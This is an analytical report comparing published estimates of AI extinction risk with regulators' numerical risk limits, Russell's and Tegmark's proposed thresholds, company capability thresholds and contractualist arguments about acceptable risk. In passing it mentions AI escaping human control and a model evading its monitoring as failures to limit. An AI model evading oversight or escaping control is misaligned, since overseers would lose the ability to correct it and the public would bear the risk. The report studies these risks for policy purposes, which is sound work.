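The cancer figures are deliberately high estimates of a frequency that nobody can observe. Schachtman Law's *Improper Reliance upon Regulatory Risk Assessments in Civil Litigation* (2022), a lawyer's blog post, quotes the EPA as saying that its standard method produces plausible upper bounds. The EPA accepts that the true risk may be zero. The committee report behind the pesticide threshold, which Adler (2005) quotes in *Against "Individual Risk"*, similarly calls for "conservative assumptions". So a pesticide that just meets the threshold probably carries a risk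 below one in a million.

Estimates of the probability of AI extinction are degrees of belief. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this personal probability, because it depends on who makes the judgement and what they know. Two weather forecasters with different information can give different chances of rain tomorrow without either making a mistake. The standard interpretation of a personal probability is the odds at which someone would be willing to bet. This is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

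Dawid, a Cambridge statistician, finds individual risk "highly problematic" as a philosophical idea but thinks people can still make practical use of it. He mentions, as one aid, a picture of a person's possible futures with the bad ones in red. Hubinger's estimate would make one future in ten red. Dawid warns against taking the picture literally, because there is only one future and nobody will ever observe the others in the picture.

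A degree of belief can also be high when the underlying frequency is either zero or one. Suppose a chemist is 10% sure that a new compound kills everyone who touches it and 90% sure that it is harmless. A person about to touch it should treat the risk of death as 10%, even though in repeated trials either everyone would die or no one would. Estimates of the probability of AI extinction may express similar uncertainty about whether superintelligence is lethal at all.

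Adler reads regulators' numerical limits on individual risk as limits on frequencies, but that doesn't seem enough to show that the limits cannot apply to AI. His definition of a de minimis test also covers degrees of belief, and regulators already apply limits to events with hardly any track record. ONR acknowledges that there is usually little experience to draw on for rare accidents with severe consequences, and that the risks can be very hard to quantify. It still applies numerical targets to them, but also expects operators to support their safety claims with several independent arguments.

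A better objection is that the NRC's safety goals leave out hazards that act on purpose. ONR does not apply its numerical targets to security either, because it holds that numbers cannot capture the planned actions of an "intelligent adversary" as they often can accidents. It instead assesses the current threat, the vulnerability of each target and the possible harm. A regulator who followed ONR's practice might ignore the percentages for AI and require specific protections.

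If these numbers can be compared at all, the ratio probably understates how far a best guess about AI exceeds the cancer threshold. The cancer figures are upper bounds, so the true risk at the threshold is probably lower than one in a million. Treating AI as regulators treat chemicals would mean using a high estimate for AI too. The upper end of the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey was 70%, though a spread of opinions is not quite the same as an upper bound on one calculation. Either approach makes AI look worse than the original ratio does, unless the people estimating its risk exaggerate more than toxicologists do.

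ONR warns that an operator who assumes the worst about a severe accident may conclude that no precaution would help and stop looking for one. It therefore prefers best estimates for such accidents, with checks on whether small changes in the assumptions lead to much worse results. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter what people did could make the same mistake.

### The four estimates against six limits

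The table divides each estimate by each limit, using annual risks for annual limits and risks over 70 years for lifetime limits. For Hubinger, the lifetime figure counts only his ten years. A ratio below 1 means the estimate is under the limit. The estimates are unadjusted, so the researchers' column still includes disempowerment and all the columns cover the whole industry.

| Limit | Reference class, 0.005% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | Researchers, 5% | Hubinger, 10% |
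|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer threshold, 1 in a million per lifetime | 50 | 3,400 | 35,000 | 100,000 |
| US nuclear objective for prompt death, 1 in 2 million a year | 1.4 | 98 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level, 1 in a million a year | 0.7 | 49 | 510 | 10,000 |
| EPA ceiling for air pollutants, 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 0.5 | 34 | 350 | 1,000 |
| UK nuclear site, accidents killing 100 or more, 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.07 | 5 | 51 | 1,000 |
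| UK limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.007 | 0.5 | 5 | 105 |

The superforecasters' estimate of 5 in 100,000 a year is about 50 times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but half the level it regards as unacceptable. It would fall in the middle region of the UK scheme, where developers would have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The researchers' estimate of 5 in 10,000 a year is above both levels.

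The limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people at a nuclear site is stricter. It is the upper of two targets that ONR sets for such accidents, and it needs no extending to larger death tolls because it already covers any toll of at least 100. The superforecasters' figure is about five times this limit. The lower target, below which ONR would not normally press for further improvements, is 1 in 10 million a year. Even the reference-class estimate is seven times that.

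This limit is still lenient for extinction, since it treats the death of 8 billion people like the death of 100. ONR also describes most of its targets as guidance for inspectors, so a site that misses one is not automatically breaking the law, but ONR would consider shutting it down.

Hubinger's estimate is above every limit in the table. It is about ten times the UK's limit for workers, which is 1 in 1,000 a year.

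### When the risk falls within one decade

The conversion formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which few people who worry about AI believe. Researchers in the survey that Portfolio reports gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which was 18 years away when they answered. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098. Someone who believes the earlier date and thinks the danger comes with such machines would expect most of the risk in the first half of the century.

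The next table shows each estimate's ratio to the UK's limit for the public, assuming that all of the estimated risk falls within ten years.

| Estimate | Even risk over its own period | All of the risk in one decade |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class, 0.005% | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Researchers, 5% | 5 | 51 |
| Hubinger, 10% | 105 | 105 |

The superforecasters' figure changes from half of the limit to nearly four times it, although each person's total chance of dying stays the same. Their near-term forecast is a reason to expect the risk to be spread somewhat unevenly over time. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an online summary of the 2022 tournament, gives their estimate of AI extinction by 2030 as 0.0001%. Over roughly eight years, that is about 1 in 8 million a year, well inside the UK's broadly acceptable region. Almost all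 of the 0.38% therefore falls after 2030.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports that the superforecasters' figure for 2100 more than quadruples if they assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070. That would put it above 1.5%, about twice the UK's limit even if the risk is spread equally over the whole period. So whether the superforecasters' estimate exceeds the limit depends partly on whether they expect very capable AI.

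The cancer threshold is a lifetime limit, so it allows the same total risk whether a person reaches it in one year or in seventy. Hubinger's estimate is therefore 100,000 times the threshold if the danger ends after a decade. If the danger continued at the same rate for 70 years, the chance of extinction would reach 52%, about 520,000 times the threshold.

Nuclear regulators already have to consider whether a short period of high risk is worse than a long period of low risk. Dismantling an old plant can raise the risk temporarily in order to remove the hazard permanently. ONR judges the process as a whole, but carefully examines any short-term rise into the unacceptable region. Some people similarly defend AI development by arguing that a dangerous transition could lead to a much safer world. But ONR always expects the operator to show that it controls the hazard throughout, and Hubinger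 fears that people will lose control of AI.

HSE is less flexible about routine precautions. It requires a guard on a dangerous machine no matter how briefly anyone uses it. On that view, a company could not excuse a missing safeguard because the risky period would be short.

### The probability that would meet each limit

The formula P = 1 − (1 − annual risk)^T also converts an annual risk limit into the AI extinction probability over T years that would just meet it. Readers can then compare the limit with their own estimate instead of choosing one of the four. The table assumes that the annual risk is constant throughout the period.

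| Limit | Over 10 years | Over 70 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer threshold | 1 in 7 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 700,000 |
| US nuclear objective for prompt death | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| EPA ceiling for air pollutants | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| UK nuclear site, 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
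| UK limit for the public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 143 | 1 in 100 |

If the danger ended after ten years, the two lifetime limits would allow a whole lifetime's risk in that decade, so the cancer threshold would permit 1 in a million and the EPA ceiling 1 in 10,000. The bottom row is the most useful for argument because it is easier to have an opinion about its round numbers than about 1 in 700,000. To meet the UK's limit for the public, the chance that AI kills everyone must be no higher than 0.1% in a decade or about 1% in a century.

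### Which conclusions survive

All four estimates exceed the US cancer threshold. The lowest is 50 times higher than it, and if five companies shared that risk equally, each company's share would still be ten times the threshold. An estimate from the rule of succession would fall below the threshold only if someone counted about a million harmless past inventions as similar to AI. Treating the cancer figures as upper bounds widens the gap.

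The superforecasters' and researchers' figures are also above every level that regulators treat as too small to worry about, as long as the comparison covers the whole forecast and leaves out the deaths AI might prevent. This holds even if only a tenth of the researchers' 5% is for literal extinction and five companies share the risk equally. Each company's share would then be about one in 100,000 a year, ten times the UK's broadly acceptable level. The superforecasters' figure, split among the five companies, gives about the same result.

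Hubinger's estimate exceeds the UK's upper limit under every conversion considered here. Even if the 10% is spread over a century instead of a decade and divided among five companies, each company would be at about twice the limit. The arithmetic is secure, but the conclusion depends entirely on his estimate. Someone who thinks it is more than 100 times too high would put AI below the limit.

The superforecasters' and researchers' figures can each fall below or above the UK's upper limit, depending on the assumptions used to convert them. The superforecasters' ratio ranges from 0.1 for one company out of five to 3.8 for the whole industry in a single dangerous decade. The researchers' ratio ranges from about 0.1, with the heavy discount above, to 51 if all of their 5% is for extinction and falls in one decade.

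The size of the estimate matters more than any of these choices. Hubinger's annual figure is about 15,000 times the reference-class figure, while moving the risk into one decade or dividing it among five companies changes a ratio by a factor of ten at most. The choice of limit can matter nearly as much, because the UK's limit for the public allows 7,000 times as much annual risk as the cancer threshold.

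## Checking published comparisons and proposed limits for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared AI with nuclear power in several talks and interviews since late 2025. Whitworth quotes the fullest version in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

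Multiplying each of Russell's limits by its ratio gives the annual risk from AI that his numbers imply. Both 1 in 100 million times 100,000 and 1 in a billion times a million equal 1 in 1,000. That is about twice the annual risk implied by the AI researchers' 2023 median and about a tenth of the annual risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. Over a century it comes to 9.5%, close to the 10% that Whitworth reports as the p(doom) of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

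### Three versions of Russell's ratio

Reports of two talks by Russell give different figures. Koch paraphrases a talk in Munich in *Germansplaining*, and Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) covers one in India.

| Report | Meltdown limit | Extinction limit | Risk from AI | AI is too dangerous by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | None given, 1 in 1,000 a year implied | 100,000 to 1 million |
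| Koch | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 10, no period | 10 million |
| Mint | 1 in 10 million a year | None given | 10–20% (companies), 60–70% (some engineers), no period | 10 million to 50 million |

The Mint figures are inconsistent. Even certain extinction would exceed a limit of one in ten million by a factor of only ten million. Russell was probably dividing by the extinction limit of one in 100 million that he used in Munich, since 10% is 10 million times that limit and 50% is 50 million times.

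Both talks also seem to divide a probability with no stated period by an annual limit, the unit error described in the previous section. If one in ten is the risk over a decade, the annual risk is about 1 in 95 and the ratio to one in 100 million is about 1 million. If it is the risk over a century, the ratio is about 105,000. Converting to annual risk therefore brings the Munich figure down to the range in Whitworth's interview, which is the version worth quoting.

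Russell also told the New Delhi audience that AI's creators admit to a 25% chance of killing "every single person on Earth". Dario Amodei has given the same figure, but his estimate also covered outcomes short of extinction.

### Which nuclear limit

Russell's meltdown limit of one in ten million is stricter than the published ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is 1,000 times looser, and its benchmark for a large early release of radioactivity is 100 times looser.

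In New Delhi, Russell said that European nuclear plants have to keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year. In Britain, that number is the lower of the regulator's two targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and the upper target is one in 100,000 a year. Russell's argument is about the risk that society accepts, so the regulator's benchmark is the relevant comparison, even though a well-designed reactor may do far better.

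If we keep his reasoning but start from the US core-damage benchmark, the extinction limit becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million a year, because he sets it 10 to 100 times below the meltdown limit. An AI risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is still 100 to 1,000 times too high, though that ratio is 1,000 times smaller than under his original benchmark.

The step from meltdown to extinction errs in the opposite direction. On the US guideline for dams, the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. By that standard, a limit only 10 to 100 times lower than the one for meltdowns would suit an accident that killed 10 to 100 times as many people. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many. Dividing the looser US benchmark by 8 million gives a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year, which is 80 times lower than the strictest limit Russell proposes.

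Koch likens a one-in-100-million extinction risk to the risk from an asteroid, which suggests another basis for the number. On this reading, people already live with a natural extinction risk of about that size, and AI should not be more dangerous than nature. This argument doesn't need the meltdown figure, but its limit is still looser than US nuclear policy, which aims to keep a reactor's contribution to 0.1% of the risk people already face. Applied to a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million, that standard would give a limit of one in 100 billion.

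Any annual limit also allows risk to build up over time. Russell compares living with superintelligence to boarding a plane that carries all of humanity and never lands, so that it "has to work perfectly for ever". At an annual risk of one in 100 million, the chance of extinction over a million years is about 1%. At the UK's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over 10,000 years is about 63%. Someone who cares about humanity's distant future would therefore want a much lower annual limit than someone who cares only about people alive today.

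### Compton's calculation and Tegmark's revival of it

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, code-named Trinity, physicists on the US bomb project considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist Arthur Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of such a reaction to be "slightly less" than one in three million.

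Other retellings of the interview put the number at three in one million, nine times as high, and present it as a limit that Compton set beforehand, with the calculated risk slightly below it. If it was a limit, it is one of the few cases of an official naming an acceptable probability of human extinction. Both figures are close to regulators' thresholds for individual risk. One in three million is a third of the US lifetime cancer threshold, and three in a million is three times that threshold but well within the range that the EPA accepts at abandoned waste sites. Compton probably did not have such thresholds in mind, since the FDA did not propose one until 1973.

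Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safer AI, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. In a 2025 paper, he and three students proposed that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark told the Guardian that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it" and that they "have to calculate the percentage". He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules. He himself estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

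Dividing 90% by one in three million gives 2.7 million, or 300,000 if the right figure is three in a million. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because Compton's number concerned a test that was about to happen and an outcome that would kill everyone, while Tegmark's concerns the loss of control over a system that does not yet exist. To turn Tegmark's number into an extinction probability, you would multiply it by the chance that somebody builds such a system and by the chance that losing control of it kills everyone. If each is 50%, the result is 22.5%.

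The methods differ too. For the Trinity test, physicists could calculate from measured quantities whether a known reaction would sustain itself in air. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. According to Koch, Russell says the companies "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work", because they grow the systems through training rather than designing them. Yet he also wants each developer to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. If he is right about how little developers understand, none of those building the most advanced systems could do so today, and his threshold would work as a ban. Russell thinks a developer could eventually pass such a test, by a difficult route that the industry is not taking.

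### Why companies measure abilities instead of probabilities

In 2024 the leading AI companies signed the Seoul commitments and promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. Most of them responded with *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, covers a model that can give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company policies and conditions for halting development in 8.

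Companies prefer to measure a model's abilities because they can test them before release. The probability of mass death also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want, and whether other people's defences work. Ziosi and colleagues note that nobody has relevant historical data for loss of control.

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended *expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, as the measure of the risk that people will misuse AI. Companies would use estimates of expected harm to set their capability thresholds, but the estimates would not determine whether to release a particular model.

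Without that link to harm, a capability threshold shows that a disaster is possible but not how likely it is. The same model may be much more dangerous when terrorist groups are recruiting biologists than when they aren't, even though its test scores would be identical. Google DeepMind comes closest to a limit on harm. Its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the company gives no number.

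Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that many existing models already gave such teams significant help, if part of its wording was taken at face value. It said that this reading missed the risks it cared about and that it would probably revise the text. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable failure rate, and aircraft makers cannot change it.

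Another gap comes from *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. This resembles the incremental risk in US cancer rules, but those rules compare a pollutant with its absence, while AI companies use various baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison shows a small increase, but the tenth model is 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk may rise this way without anybody noticing.

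Companies also tend to judge biological, cyber and other risks separately, and often don't explain how they would combine them. An AI extinction probability is a combined figure, so a framework with only separate thresholds has no equivalent to it. A model could pass every test and still have an unacceptable total risk.

### A common limit based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' differing thresholds into a shared minimum. For misuse, they estimate the extra harm from a model by comparing the world with and without it:

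extra harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

N is the number of attacks attempted each year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and h is the harm a successful attack does. They repeat the calculation for each type of attacker and add the results. They adjust the total for how freely people can use the model, since a model that anyone can download is more dangerous than one that only vetted customers can use.

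For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that open public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Their benchmark is $1 billion, taken from California's AI safety law, SB 53. To meet it, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

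They describe most of these inputs as illustrative guesses, and the figure for cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end the extra harm would still be almost $14 billion, so the conclusion about public access holds across that range. However, the calculation leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI, and the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, not a yearly total.

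The proposed minimum doesn't depend on those dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. No model managed this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. An attempt to base limits on harm ended with another capability threshold because testers can check whether a model completes an attack but not whether an estimate of future damage is right.

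The method is less useful for risks that could kill many people. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a disease to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If every stage has a 50% chance, the whole attack has a 1.6% chance of success. Helping someone with the planning does little if they still can't grow or spread the pathogen. Most tests measure knowledge, and there are no agreed AI tests for preparing and releasing the weapon, the stages with the gravest consequences. The researchers conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a minimum.

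For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose watching for a sudden acceleration in AI progress and do not estimate harm. This area is the closest to the fears of Hubinger and Russell, since automated research could produce systems that people cannot control, and it is the one area where the proposed limit is not tied to deaths.

A limit on expected harm would still imply a limit on the probability of extinction. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion as an annual benchmark for cybercrime. Treating the 50 casualties the same way would allow 50 expected deaths a year. Since extinction would kill about 8 billion people, its annual probability could be at most about 1 in 160 million. This falls within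 Russell's range, although it is based on a legal definition rather than on reactors. But lawmakers chose 50 to define a catastrophe, not to set an acceptable number of deaths per year.

The next table divides the four annual estimates from the previous section by each possible extinction limit.

| Annual limit on extinction | Reference class, 0.005% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | Researchers, 5% | Hubinger, 10% |
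|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument from the US core-damage benchmark, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 0.07 to 0.7 | 5 to 49 | 51 to 510 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Russell's looser limit, 1 in 100 million | 71 | 4,900 | 51,000 | 1 million |
| 50 expected deaths a year, 1 in 160 million | 110 | 7,800 | 82,000 | 1.7 million |
| Russell's stricter limit, 1 in a billion | 710 | 49,000 | 510,000 | 10 million |

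The reference-class estimate meets only the limit in the top row. The superforecasters' estimate is half the UK's limit for the public, but it exceeds every limit in the table.

### Whether any rule sets an acceptable probability

No law, code or company framework described in these 2026 papers sets a maximum probability of mass death, and no others appear to do so as of October 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify how many casualties make a catastrophe but don't limit its probability. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard that applies to every company.

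The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies to apply criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable and to leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. But companies can choose how to express a risk. The code's examples include a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a rating such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, and a range of percentages. A company can therefore comply without giving a probability. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the safety margin.

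Some researchers want developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while a model is in use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use safety cases for particular risks, but a safety case for catastrophe overall would require someone to decide what level is acceptable.

Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", as quoted in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In a June 2026 Guardian column, he called for licences with minimum safety standards that developers would have to meet before building and releasing the most advanced systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). In September, when Amodei proposed slowing AI development, Russell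 replied that a slower pace was the wrong goal. He wants "a barrier across the track" that a company can pass only by demonstrating that its system is safe, as he explains in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

A licence that required meeting a numerical extinction limit would be stricter than US nuclear policy, which does not make its safety goals a condition of a licence. A regulator could instead follow the FAA's rules for airliners, which limit how likely each critical system is to fail. For AI, that would mean setting separate limits on failures that developers can test for, such as a model evading its monitoring, and working out the total risk those limits imply.

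## Testing whether the thresholds express a contractualist principle

A threshold of one in a million could be a moral judgement about the risks people may impose on one another, or it could be a way to limit a regulator's workload. The ratios between AI estimates and regulators' limits are the same either way, but what people may conclude from them depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold only marks the point where an agency stops checking, someone at risk from AI can't base a moral complaint on the number alone.

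The argument for reading it as a moral judgement goes like this:

1. Regulators ignore a risk of about one in a million to each person, even when millions of people bear it.
2. Ex ante contractualism gives the same verdict. Each person has only a trivial complaint against such a risk, and nobody may add different people's complaints together.
3. So regulators act as though they accept a contractualist threshold for acceptable risk.

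The first premise only partly matches what regulators do. The second explains why small risks matter little, but not how small a risk must be before it stops mattering. Even if both premises held, regulators might have adopted the same practice for other reasons.

### One lost leg against one death

Steuwer explains the discounting of small risks with a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of people in the United States unless the government stops it. Both ways of stopping it have a side effect. One will certainly cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The other will release a cloud of dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million residents.

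Intuitively, the government should let Johnson lose his leg. A simple version of ex ante contractualism implies the opposite, because it discounts each Californian's complaint by the improbability of their death. Suppose death is 20 times as bad as losing a leg. Each Californian's complaint is then 20 divided by 40 million, or one two-millionth, as strong as Johnson's. The theory doesn't add the Californians' complaints together, so it implies that the government should release the dust and let somebody die to save a leg.

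The same discount makes a one-in-a-million risk from a pesticide look trivial. Anyone who applies the discount to the pesticide has to accept its result in California too, or identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

Steuwer relies on the fact that the victim will die because of a genetic predisposition, so one particular Californian is already certain to die if the government releases the dust. Nobody knows this person's name, but Steuwer thinks a name is morally irrelevant. He therefore gives "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" a full complaint against death, which outweighs Johnson's complaint. In the roulette-wheel version, chance picks the victim after the government has acted. No Californian faces more than a one-in-40-million chance of death beforehand, so Steuwer discounts each person's complaint by that probability and allows the government to spare Johnson's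 leg. Otsuka would still sacrifice the leg in this version.

This distinction matters for chemicals. Adler imagines a pollutant that kills people with a very rare mutation and harms no one else. If one person in a million has the mutation, the average risk is one in a million, but those few people are certain to die. On Steuwer's view, their complaints are as strong as anyone's. If a pollutant instead gave everyone a random one-in-a-million chance of death, a regulator would rate its risk the same, but people would have only trivial complaints.

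The regulators' practice fits better with the philosopher Johann Frick's version of the ex ante view. Frick holds that if finding out who will die is impossible or too burdensome, the government should treat the case as one of many small complaints. Steuwer replies that contractualism asks what officials could justify to each person under ideal conditions, so their inability to identify someone shouldn't weaken that person's complaint.

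### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from flying. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, the same number the regulators use, of being severely injured by aircraft debris over a lifetime. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm while working in his field.

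Before any aircraft takes off, each of these people has only a tiny complaint, while passengers would lose a great deal from a ban. Ex ante contractualists therefore permit air travel. Ex post contractualists consider the expected outcome, which is about ten injuries among the ten million people at risk. The chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 22,000. Somebody will almost certainly be severely injured, which is worse than any passenger's loss of trips, so the simplest ex post view would ban flying.

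Aaron James, another defender of the ex ante view, objects to the alternative mainly because "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer).

Frick's vaccination example, discussed in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), adds to the case for the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs for life. The second leaves each child with a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and otherwise in perfect health. An ex post contractualist seems to have to choose the first, because death is worse than a paralysed leg, even though this disables a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths. On the ex ante view, the second vaccine is better for every child. Frick adds that a child choosing for herself could sensibly take the second vaccine and would have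 no reason to complain if she were unlucky.

Ex post contractualists have replies, and some of them bear directly on regulation.

- **The unexploded mine.** One of a hundred labourers will hit a mine in a field. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but a 1% chance of it is only a tenth as bad. The ex ante view lets you stay in bed, although you know that someone will be maimed.
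- **Medical experiments.** A rule that picked a few people at random for painful, dangerous experiments could improve everyone's prospects in advance, because the research would benefit nearly everybody. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit rules like this.
- **Compensation.** Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb deserves compensation for the arm he actually lost. Jeb's complaint was against a one-in-a-million risk, so his compensation should shrink to match. If an arm were worth $1 million, he would get a dollar.

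Endörfer prefers the ex post view and thinks it less prohibitive than its critics claim. Perhaps nobody can reasonably reject a principle that permits flying but requires full compensation for people like Jeb. Compensation works less well for deadly risks, because nobody can compensate the dead. Suikkanen offers a compromise in which people object to a principle after living under it, but may cite the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered.

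The dispute matters much more for chemicals than for extinction, where it makes very little difference. Steuwer shows why with a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise kills none. Whoever turns out worst off has the same chance of death as any named resident, so discounting gives the same answer ex ante and ex post. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, both ex ante contractualists and ex post contractualists who discount uncertain harms should give each person a complaint a tenth as strong as one against certain death.

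### Where a cut-off could come from

Suikkanen explains that, on the ex ante view, a person measures a complaint by multiplying each possible burden by its likelihood and adding up the results. Under this proportional discounting, a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a complaint a tenth as strong as a one-in-100,000 risk does, and ten times as strong as a one-in-ten-million risk does, but the complaint never drops to zero.

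A threshold, by contrast, ignores every risk below a certain level. The difference matters whenever the reasons against reducing a risk are also weak. Under Scanlon's rule, people can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If a company could remove a one-in-ten-million risk with almost no burden on anyone, the person bearing the risk would have the stronger complaint and it would prevail, but a de minimis threshold would let the company leave the risk in place.

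Some contractualists offer cut-offs, but none is a fixed probability. Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists can disregard the full weight of a harm that isn't foreseeable. In the simplest case, he puts the boundary at roughly 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people exposed, because the expected number of victims is then one.

| People exposed | Endörfer's boundary | Expected victims if everyone's risk is one in a million |
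|---|---|---|
| 1,000 near a factory | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million in a city | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 200 million meat-eaters | 1 in 200 million | 200 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 8,000 |

Endörfer also describes a foreseeable harm as one that is almost certain to have at least one victim. This is stricter than an individual risk of 1/*n*, which gives only a 63% chance of at least one victim if the risks are independent. Reaching 95% takes an individual risk about three times as high. On either definition, the boundary matches one in a million only for populations of around a million. An ex post contractualist would have objected to the FDA's threshold for meat because it allowed up to 200 foreseeable cancers.

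A different kind of cut-off comes from *limited aggregation*, the idea that many smaller complaints can together outweigh a larger one if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Steuwer accepts a version of this. A one-in-a-million risk of death would be irrelevant next to someone's certain death, however many people bore the risk, but could count against another small burden. Regulators mostly weigh small risks against small costs per person, such as slightly more expensive food, so it is unclear whether this cut-off would ever apply.

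Scanlon and Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, rely on precautions. In 1998 Scanlon appealed to a reasonable level of care, and Kumar would permit commercial flying if airlines met standards of due care and compensated victims. Their proposals are closer to the UK's requirement to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable than to the US cancer threshold.

The most promising contractualist argument for a fixed number is probably that people need principles they can follow. Checking every tiny risk would burden everyone, so perhaps nobody could reasonably reject a rule telling officials to ignore risks below some low level. But on this argument, the right level would depend on how burdensome checking is. The rule must also be judged by the total risk it allows. A person exposed to 1,000 hazards, each with a one-in-a-million risk, faces a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is OSHA's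 threshold for workplace chemicals. That person would object to the rule because of the total risk.

### Comparing the theory with regulators' decisions

If regulators followed the ex ante view, the risk they accept for each person would not depend on the size of the population. The written thresholds often don't depend on it. The one-in-a-million figure in the Clean Air Act, for example, applies to the most exposed person, whether a hundred people live near the factory or a million.

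But officials' decisions did depend on how many people were at risk. Travis and colleagues found that the individual risk agencies left unregulated was a hundred times lower when the whole country was exposed than when few people were. Endörfer's boundary also falls as more people are exposed, but by much more. With about 240 million Americans at the time, it would have been one in 240 million, while agencies used one in a million.

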